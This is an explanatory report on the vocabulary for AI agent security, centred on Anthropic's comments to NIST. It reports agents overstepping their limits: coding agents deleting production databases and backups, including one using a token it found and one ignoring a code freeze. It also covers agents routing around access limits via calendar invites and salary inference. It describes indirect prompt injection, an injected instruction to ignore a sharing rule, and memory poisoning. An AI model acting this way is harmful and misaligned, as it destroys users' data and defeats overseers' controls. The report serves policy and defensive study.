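# Naming and Measuring the Harms of AI Agents: Why Agent Security Needs a Shared Vocabulary

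## AI agents and the argument for shared terms

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out through tools, accounts or networks. People use agents to write and run code, browse the web, answer email and make purchases. An agent can do harm because an outsider attacks it or because its user has bad intentions, and security guidance has terms for both. It can also do harm without an attacker or a malicious user, by pursuing a legitimate task in a way its user would have rejected. In March 2026 the AI developer Anthropic argued that US government security guidance has no terms for this last kind of harm, and that the harm will be hard to measure without them. Anthropic builds and sells agents, so it has a stake in how the government describes their failures.

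### From chatbot to agent

A plain chatbot takes a message and returns a reply. In *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, written for the think tank Center for a New American Security, Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) list five ways an agent differs. An agent acts, while a chatbot supplies information for a person to act on. A person has to read a chatbot's answers to use them, so oversight is built in, whereas an agent may take many steps before anyone looks. An agent also draws in material its user didn't supply, such as web pages and the output of code it has run. It may keep notes from one session to the next, and its output may become another agent's input with no person in between. Hayum and colleagues concede that the distinction is blurry, since a chatbot that can search the web is already partly an agent.

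One of their examples is an agent that answers an email for a user who wants to confirm a meeting with Bob. The agent reads Bob's message, writes a reply ("I'll be at the meeting") and sends it. The agent's language model produces only text, so other software has to send the reply. Anthropic (2026) divides the whole system into four layers.

| Layer | What it does | In the email task |
|---|---|---|
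| Model | Interprets the request and picks the next step | Drafts the reply to Bob |
| Tools | Connect the model to outside services | Read and send mail |
| Harness | Runs the loop that keeps the model working, passes it tool results, keeps the log | Hands Bob's message to the model and the draft to the sending tool |
| Execution environment | Sets hard limits on files, network and accounts | Determines which mailbox and which outside servers the agent can reach |

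Anthropic observes that most security testing looks at the model, while the harness and the environment do more to determine how bad the outcome is. A model tricked inside a sandbox (a closed environment with narrow permissions) may do little damage, but the same model may do much more if it is tricked while it has broad access to files and stored passwords. This matters for vocabulary as well as engineering, because "the model misread the request" may be accurate but omits whatever determined whether the misreading caused harm.

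### The basic terms

Three versions of Bob's email illustrate most of the terms central to the debate. In the first, which Hayum and colleagues use, the message contains a hidden instruction to send the agent's reply, with the user's calendar for the week, to a stranger's address. If the agent complies, this is indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads. A security team would prepare for it with a threat model, a statement of who or what could cause harm, by what means and to what. Here, the possible attacker is anyone who can email the user, the means is hidden text, and the target is the calendar.

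Now suppose the message is harmless, but the user is a fraudster who has the agent send Bob a false invoice. This is misuse, a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm.

In the third version, the message is harmless and the user is honest, but the agent still attaches the week's calendar to help Bob schedule the next meeting. The agent had permission, meaning that its credentials and settings technically allowed the action. But it went against the user's intent, which is what the user wanted done, whether or not anyone spelled it out. An investigator can look up permissions in configuration files, but intent is often unrecorded because few people think to add an instruction like "do not send him my calendar". This is a failure without an attacker, meaning harmful agent behaviour caused by neither an outside attack nor deliberate misuse.

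Information security traditionally protects three properties: confidentiality (only authorised people can read the information), integrity (nobody improperly alters it) and availability (authorised people can access it when they need to). The hidden instruction plainly breaches confidentiality. The third version is harder to classify because Bob read something the user did not want him to read, but the agent that sent it had valid permission to read the calendar and send mail.

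Two more terms concern record-keeping. An incident is an event that meets a stated definition and so must be handled, recorded or reported. An event outside that definition may go unrecorded, however much damage it did. A taxonomy is a set of defined categories with rules for assigning cases to them. A taxonomy by cause would put the three emails in three different categories, while one by effect would put the first and third close together, because in both cases someone received the calendar who should not have.

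### The request for comments

The question came up in a US government consultation on 8 January 2026, when the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked the public for comments on securing AI agents. CAISI has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change followed an executive order that told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

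NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) set aside the flaws that agents share with other software and named three kinds of risk that come from the models inside them. The first is adversarial attack, during training or in use. The second is a model with a deliberately placed backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. The third is an uncompromised model whose behaviour still threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability, for example through specification gaming (meeting the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose) or pursuing misaligned objectives (goals other than those its developers or users intended). In the announcement that followed on 12 January, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, NIST put the third risk more plainly, saying that models may harm security "even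 in the absence of adversarial inputs".

Two months before Anthropic responded, NIST had acknowledged that agents can cause harm without an attacker. But it did so in a set of questions rather than in guidance, and it tied the harm to the three traditional security properties. An agent that makes an unwanted purchase with a valid card does not obviously damage any of them.

CAISI also limited the consultation to agents that make persistent changes outside themselves, which excluded ordinary chatbots. It did not want comments on the misuse of agents to carry out cyberattacks, such as a criminal directing an agent against a hospital, but a hospital's own agent damaging patient records while tidying them was within scope. CAISI asked how to assess the security of a particular agent, how to detect incidents after deployment and how mature the methods are, but it asked nothing about terminology.

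In its reply of 9 March, Anthropic told CAISI that the agency's most valuable contributions would include "terminology and measurement infrastructure for agentic security". It argued that agents bring new methods of attack and also a class of harmful outcomes that existing frameworks cannot describe, in which an agent does damage without malfunctioning or exceeding its permissions. Two features of the filing call for some caution, though neither makes the argument wrong. Anthropic asks the government to favour measurement and information-sharing over technical mandates, and a shared vocabulary is among the least burdensome things a standards body can produce. It also describes the new category as failure "where nothing malfunctioned", a description that suits Anthropic as a maker of agents.

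*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a round-up of more than 80 comments for the Technology Policy Institute, reports that Microsoft, like Anthropic, found the federal definition of an incident a poor fit for an authorised agent that causes harm. Hayum and colleagues asked CAISI to help develop a shared taxonomy of anomalous agent behaviour, with common definitions of what to monitor and what should trigger an alert. Their model is ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques that the non-profit MITRE maintains. Their taxonomy would give monitoring teams signs to look for while an agent is running, whereas Anthropic mainly wants terms for describing afterwards what went wrong.

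The comments themselves use "compromised" inconsistently. NIST writes of "uncompromised" models that go wrong by themselves, and Anthropic of "non-compromised" agents. But Hayum and colleagues write that failures of alignment can produce "compromised agents absent any outside influence". Anyone who added up reports of compromised agents from organisations that follow different usages would be counting attacks together with failures that no attacker caused.

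The requests on measurement were more varied. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Google wanted benchmarks made for agents, while Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network wanted a public database of AI vulnerabilities. Researchers at Princeton wanted protocols for testing reliability, arguing that critical infrastructure needs systems that work 99.9 to 99.999 percent of the time. Definitions were a minor theme by comparison. Updated incident definitions appear in the last of Wallsten and Oh Lam's ten takeaways, as one proposal among several. They describe indirect prompt injection as the consensus top threat. Most commenters wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks.

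In May 2026, NIST published its summary of the comments as report AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Commenters widely agreed that agents present novel threats and that worry about those threats holds back adoption. They also widely agreed that the fundamental principles of cybersecurity remain relevant but will need adapting. The roles they saw for government included implementation guidance, information-sharing and the promotion of standards. Their agreement that the principles need adapting does not support the much stronger claim that a whole category of harm has no name.

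NIST's guidance is voluntary, but its choice of words still has practical consequences. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use any published standard to judge reasonable care in negligence suits, federal agencies to use it in procurement, and insurers to use it in underwriting.

### Four premises

Anthropic did not number its reasoning, and it worded parts of it more cautiously than what follows. Stated at full strength, the argument has four steps:

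1. Existing security frameworks trace harm to an attacker or to a person who misuses the system.
2. AI agents also cause harm where there is neither.
3. Nobody can count or compare harms that have no agreed definition.
4. Definitions must therefore come before measurement and standards.

A single framework in force that defines harm by an uncompromised agent would refute the first premise. Anthropic's claim concerns NIST's publications, and it cites five of them, including those on attacks and misuse. A taxonomy from another body would refute only the broader claim that the security field as a whole lacks the words. Even if the premise was true in March, it may need restating by the end of the year. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency defined a "control incident". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*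 reports that the term covers significant uninstructed actions by which agents compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, and that the agencies set it beside the statutory definition of a cybersecurity incident. NIST also plans to revise its incident-response guide, possibly with a separate part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

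The second premise would fail if every apparent case involved a hidden attacker, someone misusing the agent, or an ordinary software bug that engineers already know how to describe. Anthropic's three examples are hypothetical, but Hayum and colleagues cite a real event in which an agent deleted all the files on a user's hard drive after misunderstanding an instruction. One genuine case is enough to support the premise as stated. Anthropic goes further and calls this category "the central case" for agents that take consequential actions. If that is a claim about how often such harm occurs, then under the third premise nobody can yet know whether it is true.

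To refute the third premise, a critic would need a sound count made without an agreed definition. Such a count looks easy to produce within one organisation. Anthropic reports in the same filing that its Claude models ask for clarification on 16.4 percent of turns in the most complex tasks, more than twice the rate in the simplest, and it needed only its own definition of a complex task to obtain the figure. The premise is more plausible when figures from different companies are compared. Anthropic says that measurement without clear definitions "will be difficult", which is easier to defend than claiming it is impossible.

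The fourth step of the argument is the easiest to challenge. It would fail if useful measurement or protection could come before shared terms, and Anthropic gives some support for that view. Hard limits in the execution environment contain a failure regardless of its cause or name. Anthropic also regards the lack of a settled definition of "AI agent" as in some ways a healthy sign, because the field is still trying out many designs, and it makes its own recommendations with only a working definition.

 

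Prompt injection also shows that a missing vocabulary cannot be the whole reason measurement lags. It has a name and a definition, yet Anthropic complains that companies in regulated sectors still lack standard methods for judging how much of a problem it is for them.

Whether a given act was a failure often depends on the deployment, what the user wanted and what happened next. Anthropic accepts that no definition can settle those things in advance, and this affects all four steps. It asks for a vocabulary precise enough to compare cases across systems, and says it is not proposing a bright-line test. In the example of Bob's email, attaching the calendar is thoughtful if Bob is the user's assistant, but may harm the user if Bob is a supplier in the middle of a negotiation. The agent's action and permissions are the same in both cases. Two reviewers who share every term could therefore describe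 the act identically and still disagree about whether to count it as a failure.

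## What the terms for attacks and misuse cover

The first of the four premises is that security frameworks trace harm to an attacker or to a person misusing the system. Anyone can check this by reading the documents, the most important of which are NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and its draft guidelines on misuse.

### How NIST classifies an attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which NIST numbers AI 100-2, classifies attacks that exploit the way AI systems learn from data. It leaves other break-ins, such as stealing the password to a server running a model, to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. Vassilev and colleagues wanted to give researchers and security teams a common language, which makes their taxonomy the closest thing NIST has to the shared vocabulary Anthropic wants for agent failures. NIST corrected the file in April 2025 and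 flagged an error in the index that June, but its catalogue lists no newer edition.

The taxonomy classifies every attack under five headings. The first is the type of system: predictive AI, such as a spam filter, or generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The second is the stage of the life cycle, training or deployment. The third is the attacker's goal, defined by the property the attacker wants to violate. Availability and integrity are terms from information security, but the taxonomy follows researchers in the field in using "privacy" where a security team would say "confidentiality". Generative systems have another goal, misuse enablement, which means getting around technical restrictions the owner has put on the system's use. The fourth heading is the attacker's capabilities, which for generative AI are control over training data, the model itself, the queries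 it receives or the outside resources it reads. The fifth is how much the attacker knows about the system, from everything (a white-box attack) to almost nothing (a black-box attack).

In the first version of Bob's email, hidden text instructs the agent to send its reply and the week's calendar to a stranger. The table describes this attack under the five headings, alongside the version in which the agent attaches the calendar without being told to.

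| Heading | Hidden instruction in the email | Calendar attached unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Generative AI | Generative AI |
| Stage | Deployment | Deployment |
| Attacker's goal | Privacy compromise, and arguably integrity violation | None |
| Attacker's capabilities | Control of a resource the agent reads | None |
| Attacker's knowledge | Probably black-box | None |

The goal is the least clear-cut entry. Vassilev and colleagues describe a nearly identical attack, in which a model inside an email client forwards messages to an attacker's inbox, and they class it as a privacy compromise. But they discuss agent hijacking, which also happened here, under integrity. They allow for such overlaps, and their index lists indirect prompt injection under three goals. Anyone who counted attacks by goal and added up the totals would count this email twice.

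The attacker's capability is clearer. He never types anything into the agent but controls something it reads, which separates indirect injection from an attack by the system's own user. His knowledge may be impossible to establish afterwards. Writing a plain English sentence in white text requires very little knowledge, but researchers have also used optimisation to generate strings that trigger an injection and survive several stages of document processing. The email alone may not show how he chose the wording.

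Three of the five entries in the right-hand column are empty, which is not a defect in a scheme for recording attacks. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that a badly designed or badly built system can fail when nobody is attacking it, for example by giving inaccurate answers, but they place such failures outside "the scope of the literature on AML or the attacks in this report" (AML stands for adversarial machine learning). Anthropic correctly cites this passage as evidence that the taxonomy leaves out harm without an adversary. The calendar case may not fit even this excluded class, because an agent that attaches a calendar to be helpful has not been inaccurate, and it is debatable whether anyone designed or implemented it badly.

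The index entry for "misaligned outputs" in NIST's taxonomy covers only misalignment caused by an outsider. It describes attackers who plant instructions to make a system give false summaries, recommend fraudulent products or suppress certain sources.

The section on agents is two paragraphs long and narrower than the glossary definition, which describes software that takes "self-directed actions in service of a larger, externally-specified goal". The calendar went wrong somewhere between the self-directed action and the goal that the user specified, but the section covers only how agents inherit the weaknesses of the models inside them. An attacker who could once extract a bad answer from a model can now make an agent run arbitrary code or send out data. According to the section, security research on agents was still at an early stage in March 2025.

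They trace prompt injection to a basic feature of language models, which receive data and instructions through the same channel. They compare it with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs text typed into a form as a command. Since no current defence stops every technique, they suggest designing applications that assume injections will sometimes work. For instance, an application could use several models with different permissions or let a model reach untrusted material only through a narrow interface. An agent without access to the calendar cannot leak it to a stranger or overshare it with Bob.

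### Injection, jailbreak, hijacking and the confused deputy

Security writers have at least four terms for what went wrong when the agent obeyed the hidden text. Each describes a different aspect of the event, so all four can apply to a single email.

"Prompt injection" describes how an attack works. Vassilev and colleagues define it as an attack that exploits the combination of untrusted input with a prompt written by someone more trusted, such as the application's designer. "Jailbreak" describes an attack's purpose, which is to defeat restrictions on what a model will produce, for example by getting it to answer a request it would normally refuse. "Agent hijacking" describes the result, in which the agent carries out a task chosen by the attacker, either instead of the user's task or along with it.

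The term "confused deputy" concerns authority. Norm Hardy introduced it in 1988 with the story of a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it stored usage statistics and where the billing records were also kept. A user gave the name of the billing file as the place to put the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no right to alter that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to determine which of its permissions to use on whose behalf. The email agent is in the same position, because the stranger cannot open the calendar himself and gets the agent to use its own access for him.

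Simple cases show how jailbreaking, injection and hijacking differ. Someone who persuades a bare model, with no designer's prompt, to explain how to make a poison has jailbroken it, but this isn't an injection because there was no trusted text to inject anything into. A hidden instruction that makes an agent summarise a product review too favourably is an injection, but it may not be a jailbreak because it may not defeat any restriction. If the agent reads a hidden instruction and ignores it, someone has attempted an injection but hasn't hijacked the agent.

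Suppose instead that the text in Bob's email tells the agent to ignore its rule against sharing calendars. The text arrives by injection, but like a jailbreak, it is meant to defeat a restriction. NIST's taxonomy is inconsistent about whether this counts as a jailbreak. Its glossary defines a jailbreak as a type of direct attack, which is carried out by the system's main user. But its discussion of indirect injection, where the attacker is a third party, lists jailbreaking among the techniques.

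Cisco, the networking and security company that employs two of the taxonomy's authors, had similar trouble with its own taxonomy. The first version separated prompt injection, which it called Goal Hijacking, from jailbreaks. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* explains why the company merged the two categories nine months later. Many of the same techniques work for both, and the company expects that five researchers would disagree about how to sort the hardest attacks. A detector that has to separate such similar categories learns from poorer labels and becomes less reliable.

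Cisco reports no test of how often people disagree, so the five researchers are only an illustration. But Cisco gave up its own published distinction after trying to apply it for nine months, which is decent evidence that the line is hard to draw. It kept the source of the input and the appropriate defence as lower-level distinctions, which engineers need to fix the problem. The merger is awkward for Anthropic's argument, since both terms already had definitions and people could still be expected to apply them differently.

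Of the four terms, "confused deputy" comes closest to describing harm without an attacker. If Hardy's user had typed the billing file's name by mistake, the bills would still have been lost, and the remedy would still be to tie each permission to the request it is meant to serve. But the term requires a second party, because the deputy's error is using one party's authority for another's request. It doesn't fit the agent that attaches the calendar to help its user schedule a meeting, because that agent is using the user's authority for the user's own task.

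### When nobody knows who planted an error

A bad note in an agent's memory can come from the agent's own mistake or from an attack. For example, the email agent's notes might include the line "share the week's calendar when arranging meetings". The agent may have generalised from one occasion when the user sent a calendar to a close colleague. Or an attacker may have sent the user a document containing a sentence that looked like a statement of preference, and the agent saved it while writing a summary. Once the agent reads the note, it acts the same way in both cases: when Bob asks for a meeting weeks later, it attaches the calendar.

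Anthropic describes both cases in its filing and points out that by the time the agent acts, the defences that scan incoming material have long since cleared the document, and the action looks like normal reasoning from trusted context. The planted note may be harder to catch because the attacker words it to blend in.

Anthropic discusses both under the heading "persistent memory poisoning", an odd choice in a filing that asks for better terms, because "poisoning" implies an attacker. NIST's usage is not much help. Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning attacks as interference with a model during training, which would exclude notes an agent makes in use, but elsewhere they describe "knowledge base poisoning", in which an attacker corrupts the documents a deployed system retrieves. "Corrupted memory" would be a safer term, since it describes what an investigator finds without implying who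 was responsible.

Cisco classes such a case as Goal Hijacking if a user, an attacker, a tool response or a poisoned document introduced the new direction. If the agent adopted a materially different goal without an "identifiable external instruction", Cisco classes it as drift, part of a new group of categories for failures of autonomy. The word "identifiable" makes counts of these cases depend on logging. If the harness never recorded what the agent was reading when it wrote the note, an investigator cannot identify an instruction and may record a successful attack as drift. An organisation with poor logs would then appear to have agents that go wrong by themselves unusually often.

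The agencies' October 2026 guidance limits the term "control incident" to actions that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" had directed. National Law Review reports that the agencies treat actions produced by prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model as instructed. Whoever classifies the calendar leak under this guidance therefore also has to know where the note came from.

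Cisco and NIST also draw the boundary in different places. Suppose a faulty calendar tool returns text meant for another customer, and the agent takes it as a new task. The direction came from outside, so Cisco's rule points to Goal Hijacking. But nobody attacked the system, so NIST's taxonomy of attacks doesn't cover the event. Two organisations could agree on every fact about the event and still report it in categories that don't correspond.

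An investigator needs to know what was in the agent's context when it wrote the note, and who supplied it, to tell the note's two possible histories apart. A definition cannot recover this information once it is lost, but it could help developers recognize beforehand that the origin of each saved note is worth recording.

### What NIST means by misuse

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025), a separate set of voluntary guidelines, defines misuse risk as the risk "that an AI model will be deliberately misused to cause harm". As elsewhere in NIST's work, risk combines the probability of a harm with its size. The guidelines address harms to public safety or national security, and their examples include help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks and the generation of child sexual abuse material. The fraudster who has an agent send Bob a false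 invoice is misusing the agent, but a single invoice is well below the scale of harm that the guidelines address.

NIST's advice concerns harm caused by malicious people. NIST addresses it mainly to the companies that first develop large general-purpose models, with shorter sets of recommendations for cloud providers, app stores, outside evaluators and others. It recommends that developers write "threat profiles" before they train a model. A profile describes the malicious task, the people who might attempt it, how they could use the model and how harm would follow. The invoice fraud would fit every part of a profile, whatever its scale, but the calendar that the agent attached unprompted would not, because it involved no malicious task and nobody attempting one.

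NIST counts evading human control among the abilities that can make a model dangerous. Its definition of a dual-use foundation model, taken from a 2023 executive order, covers models that could permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". However, its guidelines address only what malicious people might do with such a model.

NIST says in a footnote that the guidelines do not cover "risks from accidental AI harms to public safety". Anthropic quotes the footnote accurately. In the main text, NIST tells developers to manage the risks the guidelines leave out as well, and refers them to its general AI Risk Management Framework and the accompanying generative AI profile.

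Another footnote in the guidelines comes closest to the problem of agents. NIST distinguishes unauthorised access, which is an intrusion, from unauthorised use, in which someone with legitimate technical access uses it for an unauthorised purpose, for example by jailbreaking a model or violating its terms of service. If an agent takes that person's place, the calendar case almost fits the second category, because the access was valid and nobody had approved the purpose. But NIST describes the access holder as "misusing" the access, and elsewhere in the guidelines misuse is deliberate. An agent that misjudges what its user would want fits that description poorly.

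The guidelines and the attack taxonomy don't use "misuse" in the same way either. The taxonomy defines misuse enablement as getting round a technical restriction, while the guidelines use "misuse" to mean deliberate harm. A researcher who jailbreaks a model to test it has therefore carried out misuse enablement but has not misused the model in the guidelines' sense. If a terrorist gets a model's help to plan an attack without meeting any resistance, that is misuse under the guidelines but not misuse enablement, because no restriction was bypassed. An analyst who combined "misuse" figures from organisations following the two documents would be counting bypassed restrictions together with attempts to hurt people.

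The guidelines remain a draft, and the January 2025 text was the second public version. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments until 15 March of that year, and the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert records the same consultation dates. Anthropic was still citing the second draft a year later, and NIST does not appear to have published a later version. Anthropic therefore somewhat overstates the guidelines' standing when it calls AI 800-1 one of NIST's "current frameworks".

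### The wording that NIST dropped

Anthropic says that the initial draft of NIST's generative AI profile (AI 600-1), from April 2024, named misalignment and badly specified goals as a risk, and that the final version of July 2024 "dropped this language entirely". If so, NIST removed language that covered harm by an uncompromised system.

Anthropic supports this by comparing one category, "Human-AI Configuration", in the two versions. According to Anthropic, the draft category included "misalignment or mis-specification of goals" and deceptive behaviour by AI systems, while the final one covers only the ways people relate to AI, such as attributing human qualities to it, relying on it too much or becoming emotionally entangled with it. The comparison is specific and easy to verify, and it supports the claim that this category became narrower. It is weaker evidence for "entirely", which applies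 to the whole document. Anthropic gives no reason for the change, so the deletion doesn't show that NIST considered the risk and rejected it.

Even the draft wording would have been of limited use for classifying agent failures. It placed misalignment alongside over-reliance, among problems in the arrangement of people and machines, and it did not separate badly specified goals from deception. An investigator would want to distinguish the two, because an agent with a badly specified goal may do exactly what its instructions say, while a deceptive agent conceals what it is doing. Restoring the sentence would put the word "misalignment" back in NIST's guidance without providing a rule for deciding which cases count. NIST has since used the term again in its January 2026 request for comments, which asked about models that pursue misaligned objectives.

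### Accidents and misalignment in other frameworks

Anthropic states its first premise in a narrower and a broader form. The narrower form concerns NIST's frameworks for securing AI systems, and the taxonomy of attacks and the misuse guidelines both support it. In the broader form, Anthropic says the gap is "a consistent pattern across the NIST corpus" and arises from a shared assumption that harm comes from an outside adversary or deliberate misuse.

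NIST's own risk-assessment guide is a counterexample to the broader form of the claim, because it covers harm that involves neither an attacker nor a misuser. SP 800-30, the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), lists accidental, structural and environmental sources of threat alongside adversarial ones. Accidental sources are people who make mistakes in their ordinary work. Structural sources are failures of equipment, environmental controls or software, for example because they have aged or run out of resources. Environmental sources include natural disasters. The guide predates most concern about AI agents, but NIST still recommends it to AI developers in its misuse guidelines.

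The guide's accidental category nearly fits the calendar case, in which an agent with valid access and no ill will did something unwelcome, but the guide reserves that category for human users and administrators. The structural category covers software only when it fails, and the email agent's software ran as it should. An organisation could extend "accidental" to agents with a single sentence, which would be a reasonable first step. However, this would group the calendar case with an agent that deletes the wrong folder because it misread a name and an agent that disables a safety check to finish sooner. Engineers would fix these problems in different ways, so they would need finer categories before counting incidents would help them much.

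The definition of red teaming, a structured search for flaws in a system, gives some support to the same objection. Both the attack taxonomy and the misuse guidelines define it broadly enough to include "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors". A tester who followed either document could find the calendar problem and would be right to report it. That phrase is too general for comparing systems, but its inclusion makes it hard to argue that NIST never considered the possibility.

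AI developers discuss misalignment in their own "frontier safety frameworks." These state which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what safeguards it will adopt if a model has them. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework included levels of "instrumental reasoning" at which a model might be able to evade oversight and undermine human control. Because NIST wrote none of these frameworks, they are evidence against the claim that the whole field lacks terms for misalignment, but not against the same claim about NIST.

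The frameworks' terms are also of little use for recording what an agent did. An incident report has to describe an event, whereas a level of instrumental reasoning describes what a model could do, which a developer assesses through tests, often before release. A model well below that level may still send a calendar to the wrong person, and exceeding it doesn't mean a model will ever do anything its users object to. The frameworks also focus on models that might work against the people overseeing them, but the agent that attached the calendar was trying to help and hid nothing.

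## Harm done within an agent's permissions

When the agent sent Bob the week's calendar unprompted, it caused a kind of harm defined by three conditions: the agent's permissions allowed the act, the user or operator did not want it, and no attacker or misuser was involved. The incident fits neither NIST's taxonomy of attacks nor its misuse guidelines.

### Permission and intent

An agent's permissions and its user's intent can diverge in either direction, which gives four combinations.

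| | The user or operator wanted it | Neither wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| **Permitted** | The agent sends Bob the confirmation | The agent attaches the week's calendar |
| **Not permitted** | The agent tries to book a room as asked, but its account can't make bookings | The agent tries to open a colleague's mailbox, which its account can't reach |

An access-control system checks only whether the agent has permission, so both acts in the top row succeed. The attempts in the bottom row normally end in an error message, unless the agent finds another way into the system.

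The table alone isn't enough to identify the class. The email with the hidden instruction also belongs at the top right, because the agent used valid permissions to do something its user would have rejected. It differs from the unprompted calendar case only in that an attacker was involved. The fraudster's invoice belongs at the top left, because the user wanted exactly what the agent did.

It also matters whose intent an investigator considers. An employee may ask an agent for information that the employer has decided it shouldn't supply. If the agent supplies it, it does what the employee intended but goes against the employer's wishes, so a useful record has to include whose wishes it went against.

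### Anthropic's three examples

In Anthropic's first example, a user tells an agent to "delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person". The user meant messages that met both conditions, but the agent deletes every message that meets either. Suppose the mailbox holds 400 emails from last month and 90 from the named person, with 12 in both groups. The user wanted only those 12 deleted, but the agent deletes 400 + 90 − 12 = 478, including 388 recent emails from other people and 78 older ones from the named person.

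The opposite mistake would have been easy to fix. If the user had wanted all 478 deleted and the agent had deleted only 12, the user could have asked it to delete the rest. So an agent that can't tell which reading is right has a reason to start with the smaller deletion or to ask the user.

Anthropic says that the traditional test of confidentiality, integrity and availability does not fit its examples, but it fits this one reasonably well. If the user can no longer open 466 emails that she wanted to keep, she has lost availability. (Whether the agent acted "without lawful authority", as the federal definition of an incident requires, is a separate matter.)

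In the second example, an agent without email access needs to send someone a message. It writes the message in the description of a one-on-one calendar invitation, which it has permission to edit, and the other person sees it there. Whether anyone should object depends on why the agent has no email access, which the settings don't show. The workaround may be welcome if nobody had got round to connecting email, but it defeats the administrator's purpose if they wanted a person to approve every message the agent sent.

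In the third example, an administrator has barred an agent from the human resources system, but the agent works out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. The reasoning can be as simple as subtraction. If a budget sets aside £310,000 for a three-person team's salaries, and offer letters show that two of them earn £95,000 and £105,000, the third earns £110,000. The agent had permission to read every document it used. Database researchers have long called this the inference problem, so the security field already has a name for part of what Anthropic describes.

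Anthropic attributes all three harms to the ability that makes agents useful, which is finding paths the user didn't spell out. That describes the invitation and the salaries well but the deletion poorly, since there the agent took the obvious path and misunderstood what the user wanted. The difference matters to engineers because asking what the user meant might have saved the emails but wouldn't have revealed that the agent was about to put salaries together.

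### Production data that coding agents deleted

Coding agents have deleted live databases. In one of the best-documented cases, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, destroyed the live systems of DataTalks.Club, an online course platform, on 26 February 2026, eleven days before Anthropic filed its comments. Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, explains how it happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

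Grigorev was using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records everything it manages in a state file. He had changed computers and left the state file behind, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began building it again. He stopped it and told the agent to find and delete only the new duplicates. Meanwhile, he fetched the old state file and gave it to the agent for comparison. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live platform. It then said it would run "terraform destroy" because that would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one by one. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it continue. Terraform deleted everything in that file, including a database with two and a half years of coursework, along with the database's automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a surviving copy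 and restored it 24 hours later.

The case meets all three conditions. Grigorev had allowed the agent to run Terraform on live infrastructure, he wanted only the duplicates removed, and nobody attacked the system or misused the agent. He knew about the command and did not stop it, which slightly complicates the question of consent. But he had agreed to delete duplicates, and he did not know that the list had changed.

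A deletion at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, is harder to classify. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and backups. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, some rental companies could not find records for people arriving to collect their cars.

Accounts differ on what the agent had been told. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that it misinterpreted a command to "clean up unused resources", but also quotes a later message in which the agent wrote to the company, "you never asked me to delete anything". A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted. But in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, the hosting company, likewise writes that nobody had told the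 agent to delete a database, and adds that it was trying to fix something unrelated. The agent's standing rules prohibited destructive commands in git, a system for tracking versions of code, unless the user explicitly asked for them. The agent deleted the database through Railway's interface, which the rule did not literally cover, though its purpose clearly did.

The agent's permissions are also in dispute. It used a token, a string of characters that works like a password, that it found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, quoted in The Daily WTF, says the company created the token only to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete data. Abdelwahab confirms that the token gave access to the whole account. He says Railway offered tokens with narrower access but didn't make the choice obvious.

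The token allowed the PocketOS deletion, but nobody had given the agent the token. An agent's permissions are better defined as covering only the credentials that someone has given it for its work. If they covered every credential it could find, an agent that came across an administrator's password could never exceed its permissions. On this definition, the PocketOS deletion was unauthorised, and the DataTalks.Club deletion is the clearer example of harm within permissions.

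An earlier case shows how badly existing labels can describe a harm. In July 2025, an agent made by the coding company Replit deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", as SFist (2025) reports. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs an incident monitor whose entry on the case, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), attributes the harm to the system's "malfunction and misuse". But the entry doesn't describe anyone misusing anything. It also says the data loss was permanent, whereas Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data. An AI system wrote the entry, and the OECD does not present it as an official view, so it is only weak evidence that trained analysts would struggle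 to find suitable terms.

### Bugs, gaming, misalignment and excessive agency

A software component has a bug when it does something other than what its designers specified. Terraform worked as specified when it deleted the course platform, so no patch to it would have helped. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes a loss that sounds closer to a bug. A junction is a folder entry that leads to another folder. If a deletion tool follows the junction when it should only remove the entry, it erases files that nobody mentioned, and a programmer can fix the fault for every user at once.

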